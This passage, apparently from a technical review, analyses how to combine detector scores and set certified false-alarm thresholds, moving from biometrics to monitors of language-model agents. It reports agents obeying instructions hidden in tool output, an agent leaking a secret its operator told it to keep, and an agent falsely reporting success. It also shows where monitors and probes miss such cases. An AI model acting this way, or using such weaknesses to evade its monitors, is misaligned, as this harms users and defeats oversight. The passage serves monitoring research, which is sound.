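Bach and colleagues recommend taking the maximum of z-scores, a method that uses benign scores twice, once to put the signals on a common scale and once to set the threshold. A few unusual benign scores can distort both steps. Biometrics researchers studied the first step early, because a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face has to combine scores from matching programs that use different scales.

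### Putting biometric scores on one scale

A biometric matcher compares two samples, such as two fingerprints, and gives a similarity score. A high score here is reassuring, since it means the samples probably come from the same person. Before adding the scores of two matchers, a designer *normalises* them, using constants calculated from a set of reference scores. *Multimodal Biometric Systems* (2010) lists four common formulas, in which s is the raw score and s′ the normalised one:

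- Min-max: s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)
- Z-score: s′ = (s − mean) / standard deviation
- Median/MAD: s′ = (s − median) / MAD, where the MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the reference scores from their own median
- Tanh: s′ = ½ [tanh(0.01 (s − mean) / standard deviation) + 1]

Suppose there are 1,000 reference scores from a standard normal distribution, and one of them is replaced by 100. A new score of 3 then changes as follows:

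| Method | Normalised value of 3 | Same, with one reference score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Z-score | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| Median/MAD | 4.45 | 4.44 |
| Tanh | 0.515 | 0.504 |

Min-max depends only on the lowest and highest reference scores, so the outlier compresses all the ordinary scores into the bottom 6% of the range. The z-score is also distorted, because the standard deviation squares distances from the mean. A single score of 100 more than triples the standard deviation but barely changes the median and the MAD.

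Any robustness in tanh has to come from how the designer estimates the mean and standard deviation. With the factor of 0.01, the tanh curve is almost a straight line for scores within ten standard deviations of the mean, so the result is close to a rescaled z-score. *Multibiometric* (2012) calls tanh robust and highly efficient, and credits it to Frank Hampel and colleagues (1986), whose estimators give extreme scores little weight. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022), which fuses face and fingerprint scores, specifies only the estimated mean and standard deviation of scores from matching pairs. If a designer uses the ordinary versions of these, tanh reacts to an outlier as the z-score does.

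The older experiments don't agree on a best method. Min-max did best in the example in *Multimodal Biometric Systems*. In *Multibiometric*, which combined prints of two finger knuckles, z-score and tanh improved recognition considerably, while min-max and median/MAD did not. Vishi and Mavroeidis (2017), in *An Evaluation of Score Level Fusion Approaches for Fingerprint and Finger-vein Biometrics*, found that tanh had by far the lowest equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people at the same rate. When they added the two scores, it was 0.083% with min-max, 0.110% with z-scores and 0.0001% with tanh.

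The tanh figure is hard to believe. Each data set had 1,000 images, which make at most 499,500 pairs, too few to measure an error rate of one in a million by counting errors. The two methods also used different constants as well as different curves. The z-score used the mean and standard deviation of scores for non-matching pairs, while tanh used the mean for matching pairs and a standard deviation from both groups. With the same constants, tanh would preserve the order of the z-scores, and the maximum rule would give identical results under both. Vishi and Mavroeidis report 0.112% for z-scores and 0.078% for tanh, so the constants must explain at least part of the difference.

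One of their results shows that fusing a good matcher with a weak one can raise the error rate. The fingerprint matcher had an error rate of 0.86% and the finger-vein matcher 7.35%, and taking the minimum of their min-max scores gave 3.81%. Sudhish (2015), in *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-Biometric Security Model*, warns of this risk and proposes a system that starts with one identifier and adds others, such as a face or a name and address, only when a set of classifiers predicts that it needs them.

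### Rare high scores from one detector

Outliers can distort the threshold more than the scale. Suppose that, for the earlier detectors A and B with a 1% false-alarm budget, 2% of B's benign scores now lie uniformly between 6 and 10. B might be a sensor that occasionally sticks, or a text detector that reacts to a rare file format. The other 98% of B's benign scores, and all of A's, are still standard normal.

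If the system alarms on the larger of the two raw scores, the threshold rises to about 8. Half of B's unusual scores exceed 8, which uses up the whole false-alarm budget. If an attack raises A's mean score by 3, A's score would still have to be five standard deviations above that raised mean to cross the threshold. The system still flags 1% of these attacks, but only because B happens to give an unusual score on 1% of all cases.

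| Rule, with a 1% false-alarm rate | A alarms above | Attacks on A detected |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of raw scores | 8.0 | 1% |
| Maximum after median/MAD | 7.8 | 1% |
| Maximum of z-scores | 5.2 | 2% |
| Maximum after min-max, 1,000 reference cases | about 2.7 | about 62% |
| Separate alarms at 0.5% each | 2.58 | 67% |

Z-scoring helps slightly because the unusual scores raise B's standard deviation to 1.5, which shrinks all of B's scores. Median/MAD, the most robust of the four normalisations, hardly helps because it measures B's ordinary spread accurately. The unusual scores therefore stay far above everything else and set the threshold. Tanh with an ordinary mean and standard deviation gives the same result as the z-score.

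Min-max does well here by luck. It maps each detector's highest reference score to 1, which roughly lines up the tails. If A had produced a single benign score of 100, min-max would have squeezed A's other scores towards zero, and detection would have fallen back to about 1%.

Separate alarms prevent B's unusual scores from raising A's threshold, which stays at 2.58, so A alone still catches 66% of the attacks on it. But with a budget of 0.5%, B's threshold is 9, and the system catches under 3% of attacks that raise B's mean by 3. B would need a budget of more than 2% to bring its threshold down into the range of its ordinary scores.

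### Conformal p-values

A fused score can be just as safe for A if it uses tail p-values, which depend only on a score's rank among benign scores. A score of 8 from B has a p-value of 1% and a score of 3 from A has a p-value of 0.13%, so A's score counts as more suspicious. Fusing by the smallest p-value detects 67% of the attacks on A, and Fisher's method detects 62%, the same as it did without the outliers.

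In practice the operator has to estimate tail p-values from a limited set of benign cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the standard estimate. With n benign reference cases, the *conformal p-value* of a new case is

p = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

The extra 1 counts the new case itself. If the new case is benign and comes from the same distribution as the reference cases, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 cases. The chance that p is at most 1% is therefore at most 1%, whatever the distribution. The smallest possible value of p is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a 0.5% share of the budget needs at least 199 reference cases before it can raise an alarm.

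This guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets an operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms for as long as the operator uses it. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, say 95%, though these sometimes reduce the number of detections.

The shared reference set causes another problem when an operator pools many cases, for example to test whether anything went wrong that day. If the reference scores happen to be low, every new case looks more suspicious. Fisher's method assumes independent p-values, so it underestimates how much the combined result varies. Bates and colleagues prove that, in large samples with three times as many new cases as reference cases, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%. They correct this by adjusting the threshold.

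### Combining conformal p-values from several detectors

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use conformal p-values to combine several detectors' scores for a single case. Their detectors look for images unlike the ones an image classifier was trained on. With K detectors and a budget α, the procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate a conformal p-value for each detector.
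2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with α/(KC), the next with 2α/(KC), and so on up to α/C, where C is a safety factor.
4. Raise an alarm if any p-value is at or below its limit.

With two detectors, a 1% budget and no safety factor, the system alarms if either p-value is at most 0.5% or both are at most 1%. This rule catches slightly more readings than separate alarms do. For example, it catches (2.4, 2.4), where each detector has a p-value of 0.8%.

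The safety factor is C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). The sum allows for any dependence between the detectors, and ε allows for the limited reference set. Magesh and colleagues prove that, if the operator's particular reference set is large enough, the false-alarm rate given that set stays within α with high probability.

The factor makes the rule stricter when only one detector gives a strong reading. With 11 detectors, the sum is 3.02, so even with ε near zero the smallest p-value has to be below a third of α/11. The union bound uses the full α/11 as its threshold and also holds under any dependence. The sorted rule is more lenient than the union bound only when at least four of the 11 detectors have low p-values.

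Magesh and colleagues motivate the method with an attack that raises one score's mean by 1 and lowers another's by 1. The sum of the scores then has the same distribution as on benign cases, so a threshold on the sum flags these attacks no more often than it flags benign cases. With a 1% false-alarm budget, separate alarms catch about 6% of the attacks, which is still poor but several times better than the sum.

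In the experiments, the detectors used three kinds of score. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a layer's activity is from what is typical for the nearest class, the Gram score checks whether correlations within a layer leave their usual range, and the energy score comes from the classifier's outputs. For DenseNet, a network trained on a collection of small photographs called CIFAR10, the detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate were:

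| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis, one layer | Gram, summed | Energy | Majority vote | Sorted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.0% | 90.0% | 42.4% | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 82.8% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 81.0% | 97.2% |
| LSUN | 84.1% | 81.8% | 96.9% | 83.8% | 97.8% |
| iSUN | 83.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 81.7% | 96.3% |

The energy score is excellent on three of the four collections but misses most of the house numbers. The sorted p-values do well on all four. The majority vote raises an alarm only when at least half of the scores cross their own thresholds, so it never benefits from one very good score.

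Part of the improvement comes from using more layers. The Mahalanobis column uses one layer, and combining only the Mahalanobis scores of four layers raises detection of ImageNet images to 95.2%. Adding Gram scores lowers it to 92.8%. Mahalanobis and energy scores together reach 98.1%, slightly better than all three kinds of score, so a weak score lowers detection even when the combination uses p-values.

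### Removing outliers from the reference set

Whether operators can safely delete a few very high benign reference scores depends on what kind of cases produced them. B's scores between 6 and 10 could come from rare cases that are truly benign, from attacks mislabelled as benign, or from a recognisable group of benign cases that always scores high. The scores would look the same in all three situations, so someone has to examine the cases.

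If the unusual cases are benign, deleting them from the reference scores pushes the false-alarm rate over its limit. Suppose the operator removes B's unusual 2% and sets thresholds for a 1% total false-alarm rate on the rest. Detection recovers to 67% for attacks on either detector, but the unusual cases still occur in use and each one raises an alarm, so the true false-alarm rate is about 3%.

*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) analyses trimming in general. Trimming changes the distribution of the reference set, so the conformal guarantee then holds exactly only for new cases from the trimmed distribution. If the measure used to decide what to trim depends on the score being calibrated, trimming can distort the calibration even when the original set was clean. Trimming also can't reduce the share of contaminated points if it keeps clean and contaminated points at the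 same rate. An operator who wants a numerical guarantee after trimming needs independent information about both effects.

Mislabelled attacks have the opposite effect. Suppose A has the whole 1% budget, and 1% of its supposedly benign reference cases are attacks that raise its score by 3. The threshold then rises from 2.33 to 2.67, and detection falls from 75% to 63%. If 5% of the reference cases are attacks, the threshold rises to about 3.85 and detection falls to 20%. The false-alarm rate also falls, to well under 0.01%, so an operator who monitors only false alarms would think the detector was working unusually well. With a 10% budget, the same 5% contamination lowers detection only from 96% to 92%.

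*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments. Contamination usually made the tests too cautious, so they detected fewer outliers rather than raising more false alarms, and this loss of detection was worst at low false-alarm rates. The paper proposes using the detector to find suspicious cases in the reference set, having people label a limited number of them, and removing only the confirmed outliers. This raised detection considerably, especially when the target false-alarm rate was low and the reference set contained few outliers.

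Labeling a few cases can be enough to correct the threshold. For example, if 1,000 reference cases include ten attacks that raise A's score by 3, the 20 highest scores would typically include about eight of the attacks. Once a reviewer labels those 20 cases and the operator removes the eight attacks, the threshold returns to 2.33, because the two remaining attacks score too low to affect it. Deleting all 20 without checking would lower the threshold to about 2.0 and roughly double the permitted false-alarm rate.

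Contamination does not always make the threshold more cautious, since some attacks score lower than benign cases. Bach and colleagues' starting ratio, for example, tends to be low for DIJA prompts. If 5% of a reference set consisted of very low-scoring attacks, the threshold would fall slightly, raising a nominal 1% false-alarm rate to 1.05%. The error is small because low-scoring attacks only dilute the reference set, whereas high-scoring attacks occupy the upper tail that determines the threshold.

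### A threshold for each benign subgroup

A single false-alarm rate can hide very different rates for different groups of benign cases. *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020), a technical report for the Australian Department of Defence, gives an example in which 97% of benign cases come from a normal distribution centred at 0 and 3% from one centred at 8. A detector that flags improbable values with a 5% false-alarm rate may flag nearly all of the smaller group and only about 2% of the larger one. If the smaller group grew to 20% of benign cases, the overall false-alarm rate would rise above 20% with no change in the detector.

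Keevers builds one detector for each subgroup and sets its threshold on that subgroup alone. Each detector models a kind of normal behaviour rather than a kind of attack. The detectors work under the all-alarm rule, so a case passes if it looks normal for at least one subgroup. The false-alarm budget doesn't need to be split, because a benign case can cause a false alarm only if it sets off its own subgroup's detector. That happens at most at the chosen rate, even if the mix of subgroups changes.

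For B, this would mean one model for ordinary benign scores and another for the group between 6 and 10. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for each group, B would alarm on scores between 2.58 and about 6, and on scores above about 10. It would again catch about two thirds of the attacks that raise its mean score by 3. But it would miss an attack that pushed the score to 8, because that score would look like one from the unusual group.

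Each additional subgroup gives an attack another way to pass as normal. Keevers measured this with handwritten digits, treating each digit as a subgroup and setting a 20% false-alarm rate for each detector. To simulate an unknown anomaly, Keevers left out one digit's detector and counted how often all the remaining detectors flagged images of that digit. With simple statistical models, they flagged 73% of the 0s but only 1% of the 1s. Autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image and try to reconstruct it, did much better overall, flagging more than 75% of the images for seven of the ten digits, but only 1% of the 1s, 24% of the 7s and 29% of the 9s. A network trained on 8s reconstructed 1s so well that it flagged just 2% of them, compared with 19% of the 8s.

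### Checking how a provider runs a language model

The same difficulties arise when a monitor combines thousands of scores from a single detector. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a company that serves a language model is running it as advertised. The provider might store the model's weights at lower precision to save money (*quantisation*), or a software bug might corrupt the choice of tokens. The customer can't expect to get the same answer by repeating the computation, because different chips round numbers differently.

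The software chooses each token by adding random noise to the model's numerical rating of each candidate and picking the one with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that makes it reproducible. A verifier who knows the seed can run the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and repeat the choice at each position. The score for each token is its *margin*, the highest total in the verifier's calculation minus the total for the token the provider returned. The margin is zero when the two choices agree, as they do for over 98% of tokens.

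Sometimes the provider returns a token that the verifier's settings exclude, which makes the margin infinite. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap every margin at a maximum taken from honest runs. They then average the capped margins over a batch of up to 10,000 tokens and raise an alarm for the batch if the average exceeds a threshold.

The cap stops a few extreme but honest tokens from dominating the average. It also limits how much a single faulty token can add. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest margins generally worked well for quantisation, while the 99.999th percentile was better for rare bugs. A well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

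Averaging works well when a fault slightly disturbs many tokens. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with an AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%, scaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantisation, this AUROC reached 0.98 with 300 tokens and 1.0 with 1,000. When the provider raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, making the model's choices slightly more random than advertised, the ordinary AUROC reached 0.77 with 10,000 tokens. The restricted AUROC stayed at chance, so the check was useless at the relevant false-alarm rates, those below 1%.

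### Why the average misses rare faults

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that makes the software ignore the model's ratings on 1% of tokens and pick at random between the two most likely candidates. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin couldn't separate this bug from honest runs on a mixture of hardware. The finite margins averaged 0.02 in one honest run on A100 chips and less than 0.01 in the buggy run on H200 chips, so changing the chip moved the average more than the bug did. The other 99% of tokens add only noise to the average, like the nine unaffected detectors in the earlier sum of ten.

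*Tail-focused pooling* takes the same margins, sets those below the 99.99th percentile to zero, caps the highest ones and averages the result. This is close to counting the extreme tokens in a batch. With 10,000 tokens, the restricted AUROC for the bug rose to 1.0.

The excluded tokens probably explain much of this recovery. When the model is very confident, even its second choice can fall outside the permitted candidates, so a random pick between the top two sometimes produces an infinite margin. This happened for about 31 in every 10,000 tokens in the buggy run and for 1 to 12 in the honest runs that used the same serving software. A count of extreme tokens shows this difference clearly, but an average over all tokens can easily hide it.

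The result comes from a simulated bug that suits tail-focused pooling particularly well. This pooling discards small margins, so it would discard much of the evidence for a fault like quantisation, which changes many tokens slightly.

A subgroup of the honest runs also scored high. Runs with a different serving program, from the company Hugging Face, had an average margin of 0.06 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, higher than the 0.05 for the model quantised to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded these runs from the main set of honest references and leave it to the user to decide whether such differences are acceptable. Including the runs would have raised the threshold and hidden real faults, but with them excluded, an honest provider who uses that program may set off the alarm. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, which amounts to a separate threshold for each setup,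 even the smallest faults became detectable within a few thousand tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend calculating several batch statistics, such as the plain average, the capped average and the tail-focused average, and either giving each its own threshold or combining them with a small classifier. Calculating them takes little computation once the verifier has the margins. However, the experiments set a 1% false-alarm rate for one statistic at a time, and several statistics would have to share that budget. Joint calibration could recover more of the budget here than it did for the nearly independent jailbreak signals, because all three statistics come from the same tokens and are likely to be high on the same honest batches.

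## Activation monitors for language-model agents

An inference check can use thousands of honest tokens to set its threshold. A language-model *agent* carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a mail program. One benign example for its monitor is often a whole task, and researchers may have only a hundred of them. This small sample limits the thresholds that an operator can justify. It also adds a disadvantage to splitting a false-alarm budget that the earlier calculations left out, because they assumed known score distributions.

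Many of these monitors are *activation probes*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that turns activations into a score. Researchers train it on cases labelled, for example, by whether an agent obeyed a malicious instruction. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation and can give a score before the agent acts.

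### Good rankings, missed cases

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes in four settings:

- Models Under Pressure (MUP): does a request involve high stakes?
- LASR: will the model Llama-3.2-3B refuse a request?
- AgentDojo: will an agent carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output?
- ST-WebAgentBench: will a browser agent fail at its task in a customer-management program?

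In each setting, Gao compared a text monitor, a probe, and a joint monitor that fuses their scores. The table gives detection rates at thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% or 10%.

| Setting | AUROC, joint | Text, 5% | Probe, 5% | Joint, 5% | Joint, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 0.957 | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 78.2% |
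| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had decided in advance that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% at both budgets, and none did. For MUP and LASR, though, the results are no worse than the AUROCs would suggest. With a 5% budget, the conservative thresholds gave the joint monitor an actual false-alarm rate of only 0.7% on MUP and 2.4% on LASR. At those rates, normally distributed scores with equal spread and the same AUROCs would give detection rates of about 48% and 57%. Fusing also helped a lot on MUP, where the text monitor and the probe each seem to have captured part of the evidence.

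The AgentDojo result is more worrying. The agent made ten attempts at each case, and Gao judged the case by its highest scores. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt crosses the threshold, and as a detection if any attempt that carried out the hidden instruction does. A case with both kinds of attempt can count as both. A secondary probe, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a 5% false-alarm budget it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to stay above the highest score from up to ten safe attempts. The main probe had an AUROC of only 0.80 when measured on whole cases.

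With a 10% budget, the false-alarm rate was 18.7% for the main probe and 20.0% for the text and joint monitors. With a 5% budget, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the chat program Slack. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

Before running the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases. The AgentDojo sample had 38, so Gao labels it insufficient. Detecting none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Gao also describes the ten attempts as a stress test, since an ordinary deployment might try each task once, and doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general.

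### Certifying a threshold from the highest benign scores

Gao's thresholds are cautious because they are certified to keep the false-alarm rate within the budget α with confidence 1 − δ. The operator scores m independent benign cases that were not used to train the monitor and sets the threshold at the r-th highest score. The system alarms only on scores above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is the highest of the m scores. Its true false-alarm rate can exceed α only if none of the m scores fell in the top α of the benign distribution. Each score misses that region with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires

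m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% budget and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and m must be at least 59. For a 10% budget at the same confidence, m must be at least 29. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 benign cases, so Gao's rule set no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao records this as an abstention because a monitor that cannot raise an alarm always has a false-alarm rate of zero.

With more benign cases, the operator can use a lower threshold. The r-th highest score is too low only if fewer than r of the m scores fell in the top α. The number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so the operator picks the largest r for which

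P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ

MUP had 69 benign cases, so its 5% threshold was the highest of their scores. For AgentDojo, with 100 benign cases, the threshold was the second highest score, and for LASR, with 372, it was the twelfth highest. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution.

Using a small benign sample leads to more missed attacks, even when the sample is large enough to certify a threshold. A threshold set at the highest of 59 benign scores has an average false-alarm rate of 1.7%, so most of a 5% budget goes unused. If benign scores are normally distributed and an attack raises them by three standard deviations, this threshold typically catches about 77% of attacks. A threshold set at the twelfth highest of 372 scores typically catches about 87%, and an exact 5% threshold would catch 91%.

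Conformal p-values can be as low as 5% with only 19 reference cases, but their guarantee holds only on average over reference sets. Gao's certificate holds for the operator's particular threshold, except in 5% of samples.

Neither guarantee covers a change in the distribution of cases. On AgentDojo, the certificate for the 10% budget put the probe's false-alarm rate below 8.9%, but the probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 benign test cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the validation cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets used different user tasks, and the scores evidently depended on the task.

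### What splitting costs in validation data

Splitting the budget gives each detector a smaller α, and the minimum number of benign cases grows almost in proportion. Gao's formula gives these minimums:

| Alarm streams | Benign cases, total budget 5% | Same, confident in all streams at once | Benign cases, total budget 1% | Same, confident in all streams at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 299 | 299 |
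| 2 | 119 | 146 | 598 | 736 |
| 3 | 179 | 244 | 898 | 1,227 |

The columns with lower numbers give 95% confidence in each stream separately, so with two streams the chance that at least one has a bad threshold can be as high as 10%. For 95% confidence in the total, the operator also has to split δ, giving each stream a 2.5% false-alarm budget and 97.5% confidence. Splitting δ raises the minimum from 119 to 146.

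An operator can use the same benign tasks to set the threshold for every detector. With two detectors, the operator needs 119 benign tasks scored by both, rather than 238, because the union bounds on false alarms and on bad thresholds hold even if the detectors are not independent.

Two of Gao's settings, MUP with 69 benign cases and AgentDojo with 100, had too few to certify separate thresholds for the text monitor and the probe, each at a 2.5% false-alarm rate. LASR had enough, and could have set each threshold at that detector's fifth-highest benign score. Together, the two detectors would then flag at most 2.7% of benign cases on average, compared with 3.2% for a single score given the whole budget. The penalty for splitting the budget therefore becomes small with a few hundred benign cases.

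Joint calibration avoids most of the extra data requirement. The operator first uses other data, such as held-out training cases, to put the two detectors on a common scale, and then freezes that scale. The operator then takes the larger of the two scaled scores as a single score, and 59 fresh benign cases are enough to certify a 5% threshold on it. The data used for scaling need no certificate of their own. With a poor scale, one detector will use more than its share of the false-alarm budget, but the certificate still limits the total. Certifying each stream separately requires the extra data, but an operator may still want to do so if different teams handle the alarms.

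### From calls to whole tasks

An agent calls its model many times during a task, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each call, as it does with each token of an answer. If each call has a 5% false-alarm rate and the calls are independent, a benign task sets off at least one alarm 23% of the time with five calls, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

Repeated calls use up the false-alarm budget just as extra detectors do. Two detectors that each score ten calls have 20 chances to raise a false alarm, so to guarantee a 5% limit per task from the union bound alone, each could flag at most 0.25% of benign calls. Calibrating on the highest score in each benign task accounts for any dependence between calls within a task. But what the operator can certify then depends on the number of tasks, and 59 calls from six tasks provide only six calibration scores.

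Gao's results on AgentDojo show how much the alarm unit matters. With a 5% false-alarm budget and the threshold recalculated for each case size, the text monitor detected 36% of unsafe cases when a case was one attempt, 19% with three attempts, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The higher threshold isn't the only cause of this drop, because adding attempts also changes which cases contain an unsafe attempt. The 36% figure is based on 14 unsafe cases and uses only the first attempt. When each of the ten attempts was evaluated separately, only four had enough benign cases to certify a 5% threshold.

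In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured how flags accumulate over longer episodes. One agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent keeps asking for it for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. A probe reads the first agent's activations at each call, before the agent writes anything. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret.

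On test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%). It flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent kept refusing, and about a quarter of all its flags were real leaks. That is a reasonable workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer. If a flag stops the agent, what matters is the share of refusing episodes with at least one flag, which was 59%. A typical refusing episode had 23 scored calls, so if each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of these episodes would have at least one flag. Flags clustered in the same episodes, but far too little to make the per-call threshold usable for stopping agents.

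Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, which flagged about one in 20 refusing episodes. At that threshold, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. This result may be optimistic, because Raghav picked the threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. The test set had 51 refusing episodes, too few to certify a 5% false-alarm rate per episode.

An all-alarm rule did no better. Raghav paired the probe with one of two text detectors: a general-purpose monitor not trained on the task, or a simple word-count classifier trained on the same calls as the probe. The system stopped an agent only if the probe and the text detector flagged the same call, again stopping at most one in 20 refusing episodes. The best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, one fewer than the probe alone. That difference is well within chance, but there is no sign of a gain. At such strict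 settings, the text detectors alone missed most leaks, so requiring them to agree with the probe discarded leaks that the probe had caught.

All these detectors read the same conversation, so a second one added little. Raghav suggests using the probe with two thresholds instead. The low one would send individual calls to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a program that checks the drafted reply, and the high one would stop the agent.

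### Tied scores

Tied scores excluded one of Blakely's detectors from the comparisons at fixed budgets, and they can also make a certified threshold fail. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that warns when an agent's run is likely to fail. It treats the whole run as the alarm unit and sets the threshold using the highest score from each successful validation run. With a nominal 10% false-alarm budget, the paper's main monitor, a recurrent neural network, caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark.

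For comparison, they also trained simple finite-state models, which place the agent in one of at most 64 states after each step and give each state a fixed risk score. Of the 48 models, 25 raised no alert on any test run because too many successful runs had passed through the highest-risk state. For example, if 15% of successful runs reach that state, alerting on it exceeds a 10% false-alarm budget, and any higher threshold produces no alerts.

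On WebArena, a set of browser tasks, none of the 12 models raised an alarm even though the threshold came from 136 successful runs, so more validation data wouldn't fix the problem. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, models with up to 16 states worked well, detecting 84% of failing runs with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

Ties can also cause the opposite error and inflate detection and false-alarm rates. Huang and colleagues increased each threshold by the smallest amount the computer could represent, so that a tied score wouldn't raise an alarm. But an earlier version of their code then compared scores at lower precision, which rounded the increase away. Tied runs raised alarms again, which inflated both rates for several models.

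Splitting a false-alarm budget between detectors makes tied scores more of a problem. A detector whose top score occurs in 8% of benign runs is usable with a 10% budget, but with a 5% share it can never raise an alarm, so its share is wasted. Fusing its score with a second one can help by separating the tied runs. For example, the system could alarm only on runs with the top score that also have an unusually high probe score.

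Monitors that are themselves language models often have the same limitation, because researchers ask them to rate on a short scale. In Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, monitors rate an agent's behaviour from 1 to 10, and the benchmark reports detection at false-alarm rates below 10%. On such a scale, any threshold that can raise an alarm has a false-alarm rate at least as high as the share of benign runs that receive a 10 at some point. If that share is 3%, no such threshold can meet a 1% budget. Pramod and colleagues lower this minimum by averaging several ratings of the same message, which allows scores between the whole numbers. If the ratings are whole numbers, averaging five of them gives up to 46 possible scores instead of ten. But averaging can't separate benign runs that receive a 10 every time.

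### Thresholds that stop working after a change

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer. It failed 71 of 361 tasks, and in 64 of those failures it reported success, so its own reports were nearly useless as a warning. The monitor reads six signals at each step, including the number of tokens written, how unusual the new screen is, and phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning. It adds their z-scores into a fused score Sₜ and accumulates that score over the run:

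Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

The system raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, a method statisticians call CUSUM (cumulative sum). Subtracting 0.5 from W at each step brings it back towards zero while the agent behaves normally.

Kumar and colleagues certified the threshold on successful runs alone, so they needed no labelled failures. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the monitor caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and had a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. They checked the certificate by splitting the successful runs at random 200 times. The false-alarm rate on unseen runs exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the certificate allows.

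Replacing the model that plans the agent's work with a stronger one lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.72 and tripled the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. The signals still carried information, but successful runs now looked different. An operator would have to collect a fresh set of successful runs after every such change, and splitting the false-alarm budget raises the number needed each time. But separate streams let the operator see which one has gone wrong, because each has its own expected false-alarm rate, whereas a fused score shows only that the total is too high.

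Thresholds can also fail to transfer even when the agent stays the same. When Raghav set the per-episode threshold on the same episodes used to train the probe, the probe flagged 29% of refusing test episodes instead of about 5%. A probe usually separates its training cases better than new ones, so a threshold set on the benign training cases is too low.

### Evidence that builds up over a run

CURA sums its evidence first across signals and then across steps. Both sums have the same weakness as the sum of A and B. With a 10% false-alarm budget, the threshold for W was about 17, so a monitor starting from zero would need a fused score above 17 to raise an alarm on a single step. Long struggles trigger alarms much more easily. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several programs, where the agent tended to repeat itself, but 22% on browser tasks and none on media-player or document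 tasks.

Separate alarms on the same six signals probably wouldn't have caught many more of the quick failures. Kumar and colleagues describe these runs as short and unremarkable, ending in a confident but false claim of success. They suggest a different detector that checks the claim when the agent makes it.

The fused signals beat the best single signal, token count, with false-alarm budgets of 10% and 20%, but not with 5%. With the 5% budget, the fused signals caught 24% of failures on held-out runs, compared with 27% for token count alone, accumulated in the same way. The fused signals caught 41% with the 10% budget and 56% with the 20% budget, compared with 34% and 38% for token count. Adding signals didn't always improve the ranking of complete runs, as a combination of eight had an AUROC of 0.828 and one of all fourteen had 0.811.

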